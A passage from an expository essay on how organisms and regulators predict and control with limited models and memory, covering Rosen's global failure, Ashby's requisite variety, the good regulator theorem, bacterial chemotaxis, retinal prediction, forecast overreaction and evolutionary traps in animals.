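and an organism's model has the right value of *a* but omits the outside influence *w*. If the model starts with the correct value of *x*, its error follows the same rule, starting from zero. Let *w* be 1 at every step. If *a* is 0.5, the error is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it never reaches 2. If *a* is 1, the error grows by 1 per step. If *a* is 2, it reaches 1,023 after ten steps. An organism can prevent this growth by measuring *x* at every step and restarting its model from the new value. Its forecast for the next step is then never wrong by more than 1, even if *a* is 2.

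Judith Rosen (2022) writes in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory* that everything changes constantly, so every accurate model eventually becomes unreliable, a process her father called temporal spanning. The arithmetic above doesn't support a claim this strong, which assumes that the change always reaches the features a model depends on. A machine with three states can still predict the sequence 0, 0, 1 after a million repetitions, and day length has followed the seasons for as long as there have been plants.

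However, a model's forecasts alone don't show whether it is out of date. In a preface to her father's book, Judith Rosen describes plants that people in western New York buy as annuals, many of which are perennials from places without a cold winter. Native plants start preparing for dormancy in August, but these perennials keep flowering until the first frost kills them. A plant could discover the error only by comparing its forecast with what happened, and the first outcome that contradicts the forecast is fatal.

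An agent that survives its errors may still take a long time to notice a change. Suppose that in the imaginary town, the chance that a day's weather matches the day before falls from 80% to 70%. Forecasts that still assume 80% then lose only 0.04 bits a day more than correct ones. Even an observer who considers only these two possibilities, and gives them equal weight at first, needs about 160 days on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the chance has changed.

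### Failure without a broken part

Suppose a new side reaction diverts half of the cell's nutrient, so that 10 units taken in now produce only 5 units of the intermediate. The nutrient still raises the enzyme's activity as before, and the level of the intermediate falls from 10 to 5. If the cell needs a level of at least 8, it now has too little, even though every enzyme would test as normal. Replacing the enzymes with new copies wouldn't help.

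Tanaka (1992), in *Anticipatory system and Systems failures*, describes what Rosen called a global failure, in which a whole system with a fixed internal model fails after its environment changes, although no particular subsystem has failed. Tanaka distinguishes two ways a controller can fail. After the environment changes, it may have no action left that meets its own standard, which he attributes to limits of prediction. It may also observe the situation too coarsely and so choose an action that meets its standard but has unacceptable results, which he attributes to limits of cognition.

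Tanaka also asked when a controller can keep choosing the right actions after observing only once. His answer is that it can if its first action is right and, whenever one action is right for several situations, some single action is also right for everything those situations turn into. Suppose a timer controls greenhouse vents that should be shut at eight on both clear and hazy days, but at noon should be open on clear days and shut on hazy ones. No setting of the timer is right for both kinds of day. The two-state machine similarly failed on 0, 0, 1 because one of its labels covered two situations that required different labels afterwards.

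In 1978, Rosen proposed global failure as a general explanation of ageing. An organism contains many arrangements like forward activation, and each relies on a fixed model of the rest of the body or of the environment. As these models drift away from what they describe, the organism regulates itself increasingly poorly, although each part still responds as it always did. On this account, repairing every worn part would not stop ageing.

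These claims have very different support. We can prove that forward activation keeps the level constant only while the link between nutrient and intermediate holds, and that leaving out an influence on *x* causes an error. But such errors don't always grow until the model is useless, because some systems damp disturbances. Experiments would have to show whether an organism's models drift that far. The explanation of ageing is a hypothesis, and it competes with theories in which parts of the body do fail, for example because damage accumulates in cells. To support it, a biologist would have to find old organisms whose parts all work normally when tested separately.

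Rosen began to argue in the appendix to his book that organisms are complex in a way that machines are not, but he wrote that the appendix contains claims that are "merely asserted". In *Life Itself* (1991) he tried to prove that no computer program can completely capture an organism. Jaeger and colleagues regard this argument as mathematically rigorous. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that its central proof is wrong, and Louie defended Rosen's position the following year. The account of global failure doesn't depend on who is right, because the cell with the side reaction is simple enough to simulate on any computer.

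### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The cell fails because its model is wrong. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), described a limit that applies even if the model is right. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), states that a regulator needs enough different responses to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances.

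Take a house whose temperature would be 8, 12, 16 or 20 °C without heating, depending on the weather. A heater adds 8 degrees when it is on:

| Disturbance: temperature without heating | Response: heater off | Response: heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 8 °C | 16 °C |
| 12 °C | 12 °C | 20 °C |
| 16 °C | 16 °C | 24 °C |
| 20 °C | 20 °C | 28 °C |

The best rule is to turn the heater on in the two colder cases, which leaves two possible temperatures, 16 and 20 °C. No rule can keep the house at a single temperature, because within each column every disturbance leads to a different result. In any table with this property, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A heater that could add 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees could keep the house at 20 °C in all four cases.

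We can also state the law in bits. Let *D* be the disturbance, *R* the response and *Z* the outcome. Someone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome, so once the response is known, the outcome is exactly as uncertain as the disturbance. Learning the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, which gives

$$\mathbb{H}(Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{H}(Z\mid R)=\mathbb{H}(D\mid R)=\mathbb{H}(D)-\mathbb{I}(D;R)$$

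If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, the disturbance has an entropy of 2 bits. A heater with two settings can carry at most 1 bit of information about it, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains in the temperature of the house. Ashby's version of this bound subtracts the entropy of the response, which is at least as large as the information the response carries about the disturbance.

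The formula shows that extra responses don't help a regulator that can't detect when to use them. Suppose the heater has four settings, but its sensor detects only whether the unheated house would be above or below 14 °C. The response then carries at most 1 bit about the weather, and at least two different temperatures will occur, as with the simpler heater. An organism's memory and senses therefore limit its control as well as its forecasts.

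An organism can avoid this limit if it doesn't have to respond to each disturbance. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it from many kinds of blow without the tortoise having to tell them apart. The limit also matters less if the organism can tolerate several outcomes. If the people in the house are comfortable at both 16 and 20 °C, two settings are enough.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

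In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its theorem is much weaker than the claim many writers have taken from the title, that anything that copes well with its surroundings, including a brain, must contain a model of them.

Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that sees the state of a system and chooses a response, possibly at random. The state and the response together determine the outcome, and the best regulators make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. If a regulator responds to the same state sometimes in a way that leads to 16 °C and sometimes in a way that leads to 20 °C, it could lower the entropy by always choosing one of them. If two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, it can drop one without changing the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always makes the same response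 to the same state.

In the theorem, a "model" is just a rule that assigns one response to each state. The rule for the house assigns "on" to 8 and 12 °C and "off" to 16 and 20 °C. If leaving the heater off were always best, the rule would assign "off" to every state, and a heater that was never turned on would count as a model of the house. The mathematician John Baez pointed out in 2016 that the proof doesn't seem to support the paper's title. The definition of "good" is also odd, since a thermostat that kept a house at exactly 5 °C all winter would count as a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby's regulator also has direct access to the current state, so it never has to remember or predict anything.

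In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version in which the regulator does have to remember. It makes observations of a hidden state, stores a summary of them, and only later learns which task it has to perform. A hiker would be in this position if she could study a map and take notes, but learned her destination only after the map was gone. To be ready for any destination, she would have to write down everything she had learned about the terrain.

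Wentworth argues that if a regulator performs as well as possible on every task and stores no more than it has to, its summary of its observations must be equivalent to the probabilities they imply for the hidden state. The argument requires tasks varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one. The regulator then groups its observations much as causal states group pasts. An agent whose memory is too small for this summary must fall short of the best possible performance on at least one task. But an animal that performs only a few tasks may need to store far less.

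Researchers have built many simple machines that perform a task well without any apparent model, which seems to contradict the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci prove that if an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates when it receives new input. One can think of such a belief as the set of situations that may accompany a given internal state while the agent is succeeding.

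The beliefs an observer attributes to a regulator may be trivial. A spring that closes a door has no record of who opened the door or how far. An observer can still attribute to the spring a single, permanent belief that the door is in one of its possible positions. Here the observer supplies the model, so good regulation is not evidence that an agent knows much about its surroundings. An organism can therefore sometimes do well in a large world with almost no model.

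### The price of perception

Most animals need to distinguish many situations, and each distinction takes resources, such as the energy to run more nerve cells. Sarah Marzen and Simon DeDeo studied how the resources needed grow with the number of states in the environment in *The Evolution of Lossy Compression* (2017). They used rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to find how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable.

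The theory starts from a penalty *d*(*s*, *p*) for perceiving *p* when the true state is *s*. The rate is the amount of information that the perception carries about the state. The smallest rate that keeps the average penalty, or distortion, at or below *D* is

$$R(D)=\min_{\mathbb{E}[d(S,P)]\,\le\, D}\ \mathbb{I}(S;P)$$

The information bottleneck works the same way, with lost information about the future as the penalty. Marzen and DeDeo instead used random penalties for confusing one state with another, to represent a large environment without any particular structure, and treated the rate as a measure of the resources perception requires.

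They found that in the high-fidelity regime, where an organism makes very few harmful errors, the information it must perceive grows with the logarithm of the number of states, or by about one bit each time the number doubles. In the low-fidelity regime, where it tolerates more errors, the amount doesn't depend on the number of states.

A rough calculation shows why the information an animal's perception requires stops growing as the world gains states. Suppose each possible confusion between two states carries a random penalty between 0 and 1, and the animal can tolerate an average penalty of 0.05. In place of the true state, it can then perceive any state whose penalty is below 0.1, chosen at random. In a world with 1,000 states, about 100 qualify, and narrowing 1,000 possibilities to 100 takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. In a world with a million states, about 100,000 qualify, so the animal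 still needs only 3.3 bits. The number of low-penalty substitutes for each state grows in proportion to the number of states.

A very small world has too few substitutes for this to work. With only four states, nearly three quarters have no other state within the limit, so the animal has to identify most states correctly. Each doubling of the number of states then requires almost one more bit, until most states have several substitutes. Marzen and DeDeo suggest that as environments become more complex, well-adapted organisms will be barely able to make the subtlest distinctions in their environment.

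This result depends on the pattern of penalties. Suppose instead that each state requires its own response, so every confusion has a penalty of 1, and the animal again tolerates an average penalty of 0.05. It must then identify the state correctly 95% of the time, which takes about 9.2 bits in a world with 1,000 equally likely states and 18.6 bits in a world with a million. The amount of information an animal needs in a large world therefore depends on how many of the world's differences require different behavior.

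Even in the low-fidelity regime, the animal keeps making mistakes. These mistakes are partly systematic, because the animal always confuses a state with others in the same group of substitutes. If one kind of mistake is far worse than its opposite, as missing a hawk is worse than fleeing from a pigeon, an animal with the best perception makes the less harmful mistake more often. The average penalty may also be low even if a rare mistake would kill the animal.

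### Worlds that no fixed model covers

Marzen and DeDeo's calculation begins with a list of states and a penalty for each possible confusion between them. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no organism starts with such a list. They adapt Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a chess program's, problems are well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where they must first work out what is relevant. Water, for example, poses different problems for different organisms. A paramecium, which is a single cell, has to drill through water because it is syrupy at that scale, while a porpoise has to deal with currents and drag.

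Jaeger and colleagues argue that no formal theory can completely describe how organisms find what is relevant. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter to an organism, and the features that do matter in different situations have no property in common. A program could search for the relevant ones, but someone would first have to define the set of features to search. Choosing that set is another search, which needs its own set, and so on without end. They conclude that organisms do something no algorithm can do completely, and compare this with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that a computer simulation can approximate an organism's behavior.

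People who model organisms on computers can build on this concession. A programmer who simulates the molecules in a bacterium and in the water around it doesn't need a list of what is relevant to the bacterium, just as the bacterium doesn't need one. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that bacteria came to distinguish food from poison through trial and error over countless generations, and a program can use trial and error too. This process also keeps the series of searches from going on forever, because the ancestors that responded to the wrong things died.

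Jaeger and colleagues would probably answer that the programmer has still fixed in advance what the simulated organisms can become. But the laws of physics and chemistry also restrict what real organisms can become, so the disagreement is about whether real chemistry can produce novelties that no program could. Gödel's theorem doesn't settle this, because a limit on what anyone can prove about a system in advance doesn't prevent a computer from simulating it. In the Game of Life, for example, no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any computer can simulate a finite pattern step by step for as long as its memory lasts.

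Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that organisms aren't computers, organisms would still be subject to the limits on memory, because no way of processing information can recover what an agent hasn't retained. Their argument draws attention to a kind of error that the theorems about memory don't cover, because those theorems compare agents that all receive the same observations. An organism may fail because it can't sense the thing that is about to harm it, as people can't sense radioactivity, and more memory wouldn't help.

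## Laboratory measurements of prediction under limited capacity

In a few simple tasks, experimenters can estimate how much an organism senses and remembers, and compare its performance with the best possible given that information. They have done this for swimming bacteria and for nerve cells in a salamander's eye. They can also compare people's forecasts of a random series with the best possible forecasts, because the experimenters generate the series.

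### How a bacterium climbs towards food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a new, largely random direction. If the concentration of a food chemical is rising as it swims, it tends to delay the next tumble, so over time it drifts towards the source. As Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, the cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past, which takes memory.

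Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information a cell gets about how fast the concentration of a chemical signal is changing, and how fast a cell with that much information could climb the gradient. The bacterium's own movement complicates the first measurement. Even a cell that ignored food would encounter a rising concentration whenever it happened to swim towards the source, so its movements would carry information about the concentration even though the cell made no use of it. Mattingly and colleagues therefore counted only the information that flows from the chemical signal to the cell.

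They proved that the amount of this information limits the cell's speed up the gradient:

$$\frac{v_d}{v_0}\;\le\;F\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\;\dot I}{12\,D_r}}$$

$v_d$ is the speed at which the cell drifts up the gradient, $v_0$ is its swimming speed, and $\dot I$ is the information it receives in bits per second. $D_r$ measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. $F$ depends on how the cell alternates between runs and tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. The proof uses rate-distortion theory, which Marzen and DeDeo applied to perception.

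With 0.01 bits per second, a cell could climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. Knowing for certain whether the concentration is rising or falling takes a whole bit, but even a small fraction of a bit improves a guess. For example, someone with 0.01 bits of information about a coin toss can call it correctly 56% of the time, and a small advantage like this adds up over a cell's many runs. The cell's highest possible speed grows with the square root of its information rate, so doubling that speed takes four times as much information.

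To estimate the information, Mattingly and colleagues stuck bacteria to glass and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of an enzyme that responds to the food receptors. They raised and lowered the concentration by 10%, ten times each, and recorded the responses of 442 cells. They also measured how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated in 262 cells at a constant concentration. Finally, they tracked freely swimming bacteria in gradients of different steepness. At a steepness of 0.1 per millimetre, the concentration rises by about 10% over each millimetre. Their fitted formulas give these values for a typical cell:

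| Steepness (per mm) | Information (bits per second) | Highest possible drift (share of swimming speed) | Measured drift (share of swimming speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 11.5% | 7.6% |

In the middle row, the cell takes almost two minutes to receive one bit. At every steepness, it reaches about 66% of the speed its information allows, with a standard error of five percentage points. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the limit is for a cell that responds instantly to the current change, while a real cell has to compare concentrations over time.

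These figures come from one attractant at one background concentration. Mattingly and colleagues also had to use two strains, a mutant carrying the fluorescent proteins for the bacteria on the glass and its parent strain for the swimming bacteria. If the two strains process signals differently, the efficiency of 66% could be too high or too low.

### Where the information is lost

Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria sense about as well as physics allows. Food molecules reach a cell at random, so even a perfect sensor could only estimate their concentration from the arrivals. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this claim in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024). They calculated how much information the arriving molecules carry about the change in concentration and measured how much of that information the enzyme's activity retains. *Nature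 Physics* published the study in 2026 under another title.

They found that *E. coli* falls far short of the physical limit. In very shallow gradients, the enzyme retains at most about 1.4% of the available information. The share rises to about 10% at a steepness of 0.4 per millimetre, mainly because the signal there is so clear that even a poor sensor can follow it quite well and a perfect one would add little. The cell isn't counting molecules much better at that steepness. It loses most of the information through random fluctuations in its own chemistry, which are much larger than the random variation in when molecules arrive.

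So *E. coli* makes good use of the information that reaches the enzyme, but most of the information available to it never gets there. The bacterium would look close to optimal if we measured only how well it uses what reaches the enzyme, and very poor if we measured only how much gets through. In simulations that Endres describes, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule would climb a few times faster.

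Endres doubts that bacteria need to be faster. He cites earlier work in which cells' climbing speed varied by only a few percent over a wide range of noise. In patchy surroundings, noise could even help by occasionally producing very long runs that carry a cell to new places. He also notes that Mattingly and colleagues relied mainly on information theory instead of a detailed simulation of the cell's chemistry, and that biologists still have to test chemotaxis in realistic ecological settings.

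### What better foresight would cost

A cell would need more protein to make its sensor less noisy, and it could otherwise use that protein to grow. In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023) calculated how well a cell can predict with fixed resources. They took the properties of *E. coli* from earlier measurements and did no new experiments.

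In the model, the cell divides its resource budget between receptors, which detect the food, and messenger molecules, which record whether the receptors are active. Each messenger molecule is either on or off, so it can store at most one bit. The cell has to predict how the food concentration will be changing about a second from now. The best clue is how the concentration is changing now, because the cell will probably still be swimming in roughly the same direction.

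A receptor detects change by comparing the current concentration with a chemical record of the average over the past few seconds, so it can't measure an instantaneous change. If the record covers a very short time, the two values hardly differ. A cell that swims straight up a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre for one second experiences a rise of only about 0.2%, which noise can easily obscure. A longer record produces a larger difference, but it also includes stretches when the cell was swimming in other directions, which reveal little about the next second.

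Each budget therefore has a best record length. At that length, the cell still falls short of the information bottleneck, the limit on how well it could predict the future from a given number of bits about the past. It stores some bits with little predictive value because the most predictive ones require too many resources. Tjalma and colleagues found that with a larger budget, the best record is shorter and the cell gets closer to the limit.

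The calculation for *E. coli* used a budget of 10,000 components and a record of about ten seconds, both based on measurements. In gradients of up to about 0.2 per millimetre, the bacterium predicts almost as well as the best design with the same budget. In steeper gradients, the best design would have a shorter record. The record of *E. coli* stays at about ten seconds, so it holds more information about the past than the best design's record but less about the future.

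Tjalma and colleagues conclude that the system has been optimised for shallow gradients. The argument would be stronger if we knew how steep the gradients are where *E. coli* lives, because almost any fixed length of record would look well chosen for some range of gradients. They acknowledge that biologists usually don't know the statistics of the signals that cells receive in nature.

This result is compatible with the finding that *E. coli* loses about 99% of the available information in shallow gradients, because the first study compares the bacterium with other cells that have the same number of components, while the second compares it with a sensor that has no internal noise. A cell with more protein could make smaller errors, so the bacterium's errors at this level come from its limited amount of protein. Neither study shows whether 10,000 components is the best number.

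### Cells in the eye that predict a moving bar

Animals with eyes have to predict because vision is slow. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, found that activity in a salamander's retina carries the most information about an object's position roughly 80 milliseconds earlier. An animal that snapped at that position would miss a moving insect.

The experimenters placed pieces of retina from larval tiger salamanders on a grid of 252 electrodes and recorded the ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain. They identified 49 cells in one experiment and 53 in the other. They showed the retina a dark bar that moved as if a spring were pulling it back to the centre of the screen while random kicks pushed it about. The bar's current position and velocity together hold all the available information about its future motion, but the kicks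 make that motion partly unpredictable.

To measure how much information the cells carry about the future, Palmer and colleagues made 30 endings for the bar's path and gave each one 100 beginnings. If a group of cells tends to fire in one pattern before the first ending and in another before the second, whatever the beginning was, then their activity carries information about which ending is coming.

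Palmer and colleagues compared this with the most information that a group could carry about the future, given how much it retains about the past. A group can fall well below that maximum by retaining information that is less useful for prediction. For example, 0.42 bits about the bar's past can provide 0.40 bits about its state one frame later if they mostly describe its position, but only 0.18 bits if they mostly describe its speed.

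One group of five cells retained 0.11 bits about the past, which could provide at most 0.097 bits about the future. The group reached 98% (±39 percentage points) of this maximum. In one recording, each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group that came close to its maximum. The 2015 published version of *Predictive information in a sensory population* makes this claim for nearly every cell.

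The estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure for the five cells could easily be 60%. The claim about all the cells also depends on selecting among many groups. Each cell in a population of 53 belongs to 270,725 groups of five, and if researchers examine enough groups with estimates this uncertain, some will appear close to the limit by chance. Palmer and colleagues accept that many groups are not close, but argue that this is expected of random groups because the brain may read out only certain combinations of cells.

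Later work provides stronger evidence that the retina predicts than that it predicts almost perfectly. *Learning to make external sensory stimulus predictions using internal correlations* (2017) studied how the brain could learn to read out such predictions, but it used an existing recording of 53 salamander cells, so it is not an independent replication. In *Synergy in the encoding of a moving bar by a retina* (2020), Chen, Lin and Chen showed a randomly moving bar to bullfrog retinas and found that some ganglion cells are predictive. They measured how the information in a cell's activity depends on the time shift between that activity and the bar's position. This measurement can show that a cell predicts, but not how close its prediction comes to the maximum possible.

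Even a group that reaches the limit may predict poorly. If the estimate is right, the five salamander cells use the little information they retain almost as well as possible. But 0.097 bits is much less than the bar's past could reveal, so their excess error is large and the brain would still be very uncertain about the bar.

### People who overreact to the latest number

How much a change in prices, sales or temperatures today should alter a forecast depends on how persistent the series is. Suppose a series has a long-run average of 100 and has just reached 120. If its persistence is zero, each value is independent of the last, so the best forecast of the next value is 100. With a persistence of 0.5, half of the deviation should remain, so the best forecast is 110. With a persistence of 1, the series doesn't tend to return to an average, so the best forecast is 120.

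*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports a large randomised experiment in which participants forecast series with stable statistical properties. The researchers generated the series, so they knew the best forecast at every step and controlled what participants had seen. In surveys of real forecasters, by contrast, a forecast that looks wrong may rest on information the researcher lacks.

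The participants overreacted to the latest observation, forecasting too high after an unusually high value and too low after an unusually low one. The overreaction was stronger when the series was less persistent and when people had to forecast further ahead. These errors are systematic, since an observer who knows the latest value can predict which way the next forecast will be wrong.

Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, found a similar tendency in an earlier experiment. Their participants extrapolated from recent changes and also stayed close to their own earlier forecasts, but the extrapolation was stronger. Participants showed little sign of learning, and the result hardly varied with the experimental setting. All three economists also worked on the later experiment, so the two studies aren't independent.

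Participants who forecast an abstract series in the laboratory see only a high number, where a shopkeeper may know that a busy week was due to a festival. Still, overreaction isn't confined to abstract series. Ma (2020), in a discussion of *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, notes that it is common in surveys as well as experiments, and in forecasts of economic and financial variables, especially when persistence is low or the forecast horizon is long.

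### Forecasting with an imprecise memory

Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2024), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, propose that people overreact because they make the best use of a memory that takes effort to keep precise. Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of limited attention assumes that people remember their own earlier thoughts perfectly and without effort. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues drop that assumption and limit the mutual information between what people knew and what they remember of it.

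A simple case shows how a poor memory can cause overreaction. Suppose a forecaster knows how persistent a series is but has to learn its long-run average. With $x_t$ as the latest value, $\rho$ as the persistence and $\hat\mu$ as the estimated average, the best forecast for *h* steps ahead is

$$\rho^h x_t+(1-\rho^h)\,\hat\mu$$

With a perfect memory, the estimate of the average becomes more and more stable. If the values are independent, the hundredth one counts for only 1% of the estimate, so an unusual value hardly changes it.

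Now suppose that the forecaster's memory of the average picks up a random error at every step. If the values have a standard deviation of 20 and the memory error has a standard deviation of about 4.5, the best weight for each new value stops falling at 20%. A forecaster who remembers an average of 100 and then sees 120 should revise the average to 104. The revision is reasonable because the remembered average may well be wrong, but someone with the complete record would have left it almost unchanged.

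The table shows what happens after a value of 120 if the true average is 100 and the forecaster revises the estimate to 104. For simplicity, it uses the same revision at every level of persistence:

| Persistence | Next value: best forecast | Next value: imprecise memory | Five steps ahead: best forecast | Five steps ahead: imprecise memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 104 | 100 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 112 | 100.6 | 104.5 |
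| 0.9 | 118 | 118.4 | 111.8 | 113.4 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The overreaction in forecasts of the next value is 4 points at a persistence of 0 and falls to zero at a persistence of 1, because the average matters less for a more persistent series. At the two levels in between, the overreaction is larger for forecasts five steps ahead than for the next value, because the longer forecast relies more on the average. Afrouzi and colleagues found these two patterns.

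The theory has other testable consequences. Two people who see the same series should give different forecasts, because their memories err in different ways. People's average forecast should also stay biased however long they watch. The bias changes over time, but Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues show that it never settles at zero. Hellman and Cover found a similar lower limit on error for finite memories.

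Wilson's decision maker also makes the best use of a limited memory, but he becomes stubborn rather than overreacting. He has to choose between two fixed possibilities, while the forecaster here estimates a quantity that can take any value. Limited memory can therefore produce stubbornness in one task and overreaction in another, so neither bias alone is a sign of a poor memory.

### Other explanations for overreaction

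A forecaster who can see the whole series on a screen doesn't need to remember it. For a capacity limit to explain overreaction in that case, it would have to limit how much of the past the forecaster uses. Afrouzi and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind, in which the latest observation comes to mind readily and using earlier ones takes effort.

People may also misjudge how persistent a series is. Someone who believes a series of independent values has a persistence of 0.2 will forecast 104 after a value of 120, the same as the forecaster with an imprecise memory. The two explanations differ for forecasts further ahead. Five steps ahead, the person who misjudges persistence forecasts 100, expecting almost all of the deviation to have disappeared, while the forecaster with an imprecise memory still forecasts 104.

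A third explanation, called diagnostic expectations, is that people exaggerate whatever the latest news has made more likely. In its usual form, this theory does not readily explain why people overreact more as persistence falls. When the values in a series are independent, news makes no future value more likely, so people would have nothing to exaggerate. Afrouzi and colleagues report that commonly used models of expectations don't easily account for their findings.

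*Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025, revised July 2026) describes an experiment designed to test three theories of overreaction: misjudged persistence, diagnostic expectations and overconfidence in one's own information. Participants repeatedly estimate the current value of a random variable and forecast the next one, and are paid for accuracy. Asking for both helps to separate the theories, because people who trust their information too much should already be wrong about the current value, while people who misjudge persistence should go wrong in the step from the current value to the next. Imprecise memory isn't one of the three theories, so the experiment can't settle whether memory causes overreaction.

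Giving some participants a running average of everything they have seen would test the role of memory more directly. Overreaction should almost disappear in this group if it comes from an imprecise memory of the average, but remain if it comes from misjudging persistence.

### From the laboratory to natural settings

All these experiments depend on the researchers knowing the statistics of the task. Palmer and colleagues chose a bar whose movement is simple enough for a formula to give the maximum possible foresight. They also showed the retina a film of fish swimming among plants, and found that groups of cells carried information about their own future activity for hundreds of milliseconds. But they compared the cells with a theoretical maximum only for the bar, because the maximum is generally hard to calculate. Without it, nobody can say how much of an animal's error is due to its limits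 and how much to chance in the world.

Experiments on bacteria and the retina show that living cells can use a small capacity well in a simple task, although the evidence for the retina is much less precise. We can't infer that cells do equally well in nature. A laboratory gradient is steady and contains one food chemical, while a bacterium in a gut may encounter several that shift as other bacteria eat them. A ten-second record may suit those conditions poorly, or better than the laboratory results suggest.

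The experiments with people show systematic errors even in series with stable rules, but they don't show that these errors are unavoidable. A participant with a spreadsheet could estimate the average and the persistence from past values and avoid most of the overreaction. Outside the laboratory, people can often keep records or ask someone who has. They also face series whose rules change without warning, where giving extra weight to the latest value may work better than relying on the long-run average.

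## Wild animals misled by changed environments

People have transformed many habitats within a few generations of the animals that live there. Biologists have found beetles courting beer bottles, mayflies laying eggs on roads and turtles eating plastic. These animals keep responding to cues that used to be good signs of mates, water or food.

### How a reliable cue fails

An animal often has to choose before it can find out what matters. A mayfly can't test whether her eggs will survive in a particular place, and a bird can't see how many caterpillars there will be when her chicks are hungry. Both rely on a cue, something they can sense now that used to accompany a good result. Animals inherit many of their responses to such cues, as plants inherit their response to shortening days, and they keep responding the same way after the cue stops predicting the result. *Ecological and evolutionary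 traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this an evolutionary trap. It is an example of the drift Rosen described between a model and the thing it models.

National Geographic (2013) illustrates the idea with a Cuban tree frog that tried to eat a Christmas light. Attacking small glowing things presumably used to get frogs a meal, and Christmas lights haven't existed long enough to change the habit. The article discusses a review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps*.

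A trap is worst when the new object gives a stronger cue than the real thing. Animals may then prefer the option that is worst for their survival or reproduction (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019).

A convincing study of an ecological trap has to show that animals prefer an option and that they do worse with it than with others they could have chosen. Strange behaviour alone isn't enough. Many well-known cases meet only one of the two conditions. Robertson warns in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* that much of the literature cited in support of traps "may be weak at best".

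### Beetles and beer bottles

In September 1981, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. The females are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also golden brown and had rows of small bumps near the base. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the colour and the light reflected from the bumps attracted the males.

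The researchers tested this by putting four stubby beer bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and all of them stayed until they were pulled off. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Crew adds in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that the beetles ignored bottles of other shades.

Six males on four bottles are enough to show that the mistake recurs. But the test included no smooth bottle of the same brown, so it couldn't separate colour from texture. Later sightings suggest that colour matters a great deal. In 2015, park rangers saw dozens of males trying to mate with bright orange safety equipment. *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879* (Weir, 2008) also mentions a male on a piece of orange peel, but the peel is dimpled too, so texture could have attracted him.

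There is much less evidence that the bottles harmed the species. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that brewers removed the bumps when they learned that their bottles were affecting the beetle population, but this seems to be a rumour. Gwynne and Rentz wrote only that discarded bottles could interfere with the beetles' mating, and they didn't measure the effect on beetle numbers.

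### Mayflies on the road

The evidence on mayflies is better because the researchers tested competing explanations. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) had for years watched mayflies swarm, mate and lay eggs on a dry asphalt road beside a creek near Budapest. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those she lays on the road die. Other biologists had suggested that mayflies use roads only as landmarks for gathering, or that they mistake wet roads for water. Neither suggestion explains why they lay eggs on dry asphalt.

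*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* proposes that mayflies recognise water by the polarised light it reflects. Sunlight vibrates in all directions, but after reflecting off a smooth horizontal surface such as water, it vibrates mostly horizontally. Many water insects can see this difference. Dark, smooth asphalt reflects light in the same way.

To test the idea, they laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each. These are the totals for one species on one evening in May 1997, from 24 counts of 30 seconds each:

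| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100%) | Polarisation of reflected light | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

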